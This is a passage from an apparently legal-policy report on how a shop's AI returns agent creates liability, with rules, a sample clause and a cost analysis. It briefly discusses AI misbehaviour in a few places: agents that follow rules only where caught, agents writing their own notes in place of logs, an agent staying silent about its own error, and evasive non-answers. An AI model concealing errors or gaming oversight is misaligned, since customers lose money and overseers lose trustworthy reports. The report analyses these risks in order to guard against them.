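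Even a highly accurate agent makes many errors when it talks to a lot of people. At 98% accuracy, it gives about 2,000 wrong answers in 100,000. If errors are independent, the chance that 50 customers in a row all get correct answers is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.9% accuracy, which still means about 100 wrong answers in 100,000.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If most of the 2,000 concerned cameras bought in a sale, nearly everyone who asked about sale cameras might get wrong information while other customers had no trouble. That is bad for those customers, but the shop could find the pattern and fix it with one change.

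The Hamm court thought a firm should make sure before launch that its agent can answer the obvious questions. The shop could ask its agent about the returns period in 1,000 different ways, including leading questions such as "I've got 60 days, haven't I?" But an agent with a true error rate of 0.3% would still answer all 1,000 correctly about one time in twenty, and it would make about 300 errors in 100,000 answers. The specification therefore has to cover what happens after a mistake as well as how to avoid one.

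### Rules for the camera shop

When a customer asks about the terms, the agent should show her the sentence that answers her question, with a link. Ideally, ordinary software copies the sentence from the returns page so that the model can't alter it. This addresses both misrepresentation and the customer's duty to check. A link alone did not protect Air Canada in *Moffatt*, but a quotation beside the answer makes a discrepancy hard to miss. The shop can also keep the return period in one place instead of copying it into a prompt and forgetting to update it. However, the agent will repeat any error in the source, much as Who Gives A Crap's agent confirmed a mistyped price.

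**The agent should make clear whether it is reporting, interpreting or promising.** "Our terms give you 30 days" is a report, "I read that as 30 days from delivery" is an interpretation, and "We'll accept it until day 60" is a promise. Distinct wording for each makes a later dispute much simpler, because misrepresentation and estoppel by representation deal with false reports, while a promise raises questions of authority and consideration. Presenting a statement as an interpretation won't always excuse it, because a customer may reasonably assume that a shop's agent knows how the shop reads its own terms.

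**The agent should tell customers about limits on its authority.** A ban in the prompt does not reduce apparent authority, so if the agent can't grant extensions, it should say so when a customer asks for one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* recommends that developers disclose system prompts. Disclosure would help researchers and regulators more than a camera buyer, who is no more likely to study a prompt than the terms. A sentence in the chat when she asks for an extension would help her more.

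**A person should confirm unusual commitments.** *First Energy* and *Kelly v Fraser* show that a firm can be bound when it lets someone announce its decisions. The safest course is to make sure the firm has actually made a decision before the agent announces it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The shop could require approval for anything more generous than its published terms, a rule that is easier for an agent to apply than a general instruction to check unusual cases. If 500 of 100,000 answers needed approval and each took an employee two minutes, the work would take under 17 hours.

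**The shop should log the agent's answers and read a sample.** A log shows what the agent said and whether errors are isolated or have become a practice. If managers read about an error and ignore it, the shop becomes more answerable for it, but never reading the log is no safer. The agent should not be able to edit the log. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that agents write part of their own future context through summaries, memories and notes, so an agent's own notes are a poor substitute for a log.

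**Correcting past errors**

When Aesthetify changed its chatbot's prompt and added a filter, it protected only people who asked later. The rules on waiver and estoppel require the shop to tell the customers it has already misled while they can still act, so it must check the agent's answers often enough to find errors in time. Suppose the agent misinforms a customer on day 20 and her deadline for a return is day 30. A weekly check of every answer about returns finds the error by day 27, which leaves her at least three days. A monthly check may not find it until day 50, after the deadline. If too little time is left, the shop should give her a new deadline.

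### Authority that outsiders can verify

A chat message about the agent's powers comes from the agent itself, and under agency law an agent can't vouch for its own authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that the person delegating a task issue a cryptographically signed digital credential that identifies the agent and lists what it may do. A third party can then check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people give an app access to their calendar or log in with an existing account.

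South and colleagues object that current limits on agents are one-sided. A firm can restrict an agent through its prompt or block certain actions, but the other party doesn't learn of the restriction. In their example, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with credentials that don't show it can't process video. It bases a diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat that it didn't use all the available information. The doctor overlooks the caveat. If the credentials had included the limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

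Their scheme is mainly for people who send agents to deal with online services, but they also discuss agents that represent organisations, such as a hospital's agent submitting a claim to an insurer's. The shop could likewise sign a credential stating that its agent may report the returns period but not extend it, and may issue refunds up to £500. In agency law, that credential would be the shop's own statement about the agent's authority, which the buyers in *Armagas* lacked. It would also expose a fake copy of the shop's website.

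This would work best if the customer had an agent too, because software can check a credential before every purchase. A person typing into a chat window would need her browser or the shop's app to display the result in plain words. A credential can prove that the agent has authority to state the returns period, but not that the period it states is correct. In version A, the customer could verify the credential in full and still be wrongly told 60 days.

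### A sample clause

The shop could put the following in its agent's operating instructions:

> 1. For any question about returns, show the customer the relevant sentence from the returns page, with the link and the last date she can return the item.
> 2. If the page conflicts with these instructions or doesn't answer the question, tell her that you are checking. Give her the earliest date that might apply, and pass the question to the returns team.
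> 3. You may state the returns period but not extend it. If she asks for longer, tell her that you can't extend it, offer to ask the team, and explain that an extension is approved only when it appears on her order.
> 4. If you or another assistant may have given her a later date, tell her about the discrepancy. Do not refuse the return. Send the team the earlier conversation.
> 5. Never say that a request has been sent, approved or refused unless the records show it.

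The clause can be tested on both versions of the camera example.

| Situation | Version A: she asks before buying | Version B: she asks on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the clause | She learns that she has 30 days and decides whether to buy | She learns that she has ten days left, returns the camera and gets £400 |
| The prompt still contains a 60-day promotion | The agent gives 30 days as the safe period and checks whether she has longer | The agent gives day 30 as the safe date, so waiting for the team costs her nothing |
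| The agent writes "60 days" beside a quotation giving 30 | She can see the conflict before she pays | She can see the conflict while she still has time |
| She comes back on day 45 after being told 60 | The agent sends the case to the team | The agent sends the case to the team |

In version A, the clause may lose the shop a customer who wanted 60 days. That is the right result, because the shop would otherwise have made the sale with a false statement.

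The third row is the least certain. The quotation gives the shopper a reason to doubt the answer, but a court could decide that someone who got a direct answer to a direct question did not have to compare it with the text below. If the agent makes this mistake often, the shop would be relying on customers to catch it. Software that compares the two numbers and holds back the message if they differ would be a better safeguard.

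The clause leaves the decision in the last row to staff. They can weigh the customer's legal claim and the goodwill at stake, or simply honour the answer. If they always honour it, the shop will establish a practice of honouring its agent's mistakes, so they should record their reasons.

The agent's earlier answer had no authority in the Model Spec's ranking. Part 4 corrects for this through a developer-level instruction in which the shop gives that answer some weight. Part 5 would have prohibited the false message about Finance.

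### Why avoiding liability is the wrong goal for the agent

Rules about loss decide who pays after something has gone wrong. They give little guidance on what a good agent should do beforehand, so the earlier parts of this report don't amount to a list of statements an agent should be trained to avoid.

Some harmful answers lead to no liability. Suppose the agent tells a customer that her returns period has ended when she has ten days left. If she never finds out, she won't claim, and the shop keeps her £400. Similarly, a person who relies on a tax authority's chatbot that understates their tax may still owe the full amount. Training an agent only on the cost of claims would not discourage either error. A firm can also be liable when its agent has done nothing wrong, for example when the agent accurately passes on a promotion that a manager published by mistake.

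Silence is an even bigger problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth v to the shop, a wrong one costs it L, and the agent is wrong with probability p. Answering pays only if

(1 − p)v > pL.

With an error rate of 2% and a cost of £150 per error, the value of a correct answer, v, has to be more than about £3.06 for answering to be worthwhile. If the firm counts only liability, v is zero, and the agent should never answer but send every customer to the terms and conditions instead.

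That evasiveness can leave the customer with a loss that the shop doesn't bear. Suppose a customer wrongly believes she has 60 days to return a purchase because another shop gave her that long. On day 20 she asks the agent about returns, and it replies that they are subject to the applicable terms. She doesn't read the terms, misses the deadline and loses £150. The shop made no false statement, so she probably has no claim, but a competent clerk would have told her the deadline.

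*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues more generally against relying on penalties in training. Training rewards an agent for following a rule only where someone would notice a deviation, so an agent that follows the rule everywhere earns the same reward as one that follows it only when someone might notice. The paper argues that demonstrations of good behaviour don't solve this, because they also leave out conduct that nobody notices. It proposes enforcing norms through a separate channel that training doesn't reward and the agent can't write to.

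Liability has the same weakness, since a firm pays only if a customer discovers the error, keeps the evidence and complains. An agent won't necessarily learn to exploit this, because a model could learn honesty from the cases people check and apply it to the rest. How often that happens is an empirical question. In the meantime, the shop can use software that inserts the official sentence, a refund system with its own limits and a log the agent can't edit, all of which work whatever the agent has learned.

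The legal rules are still useful to whoever writes the specification. Apparent authority and reasonable reliance both depend on how things looked to the customer, which a firm may have stopped considering after months of work on its prompt. Liability also gives managers a sensible reason to pay for testing and corrections, though avoiding it is a poor objective for the agent.

The difference appears if the agent discovers on day 40 that it mistakenly told the customer she had 60 days. Her original deadline has passed, and telling her about the error gives her evidence against the shop. An agent that minimised liability would keep quiet in case she never asked for a refund. Part 4 of the clause requires the agent to tell her and send the case to the returns team, which can still agree a date with her before she loses any money.
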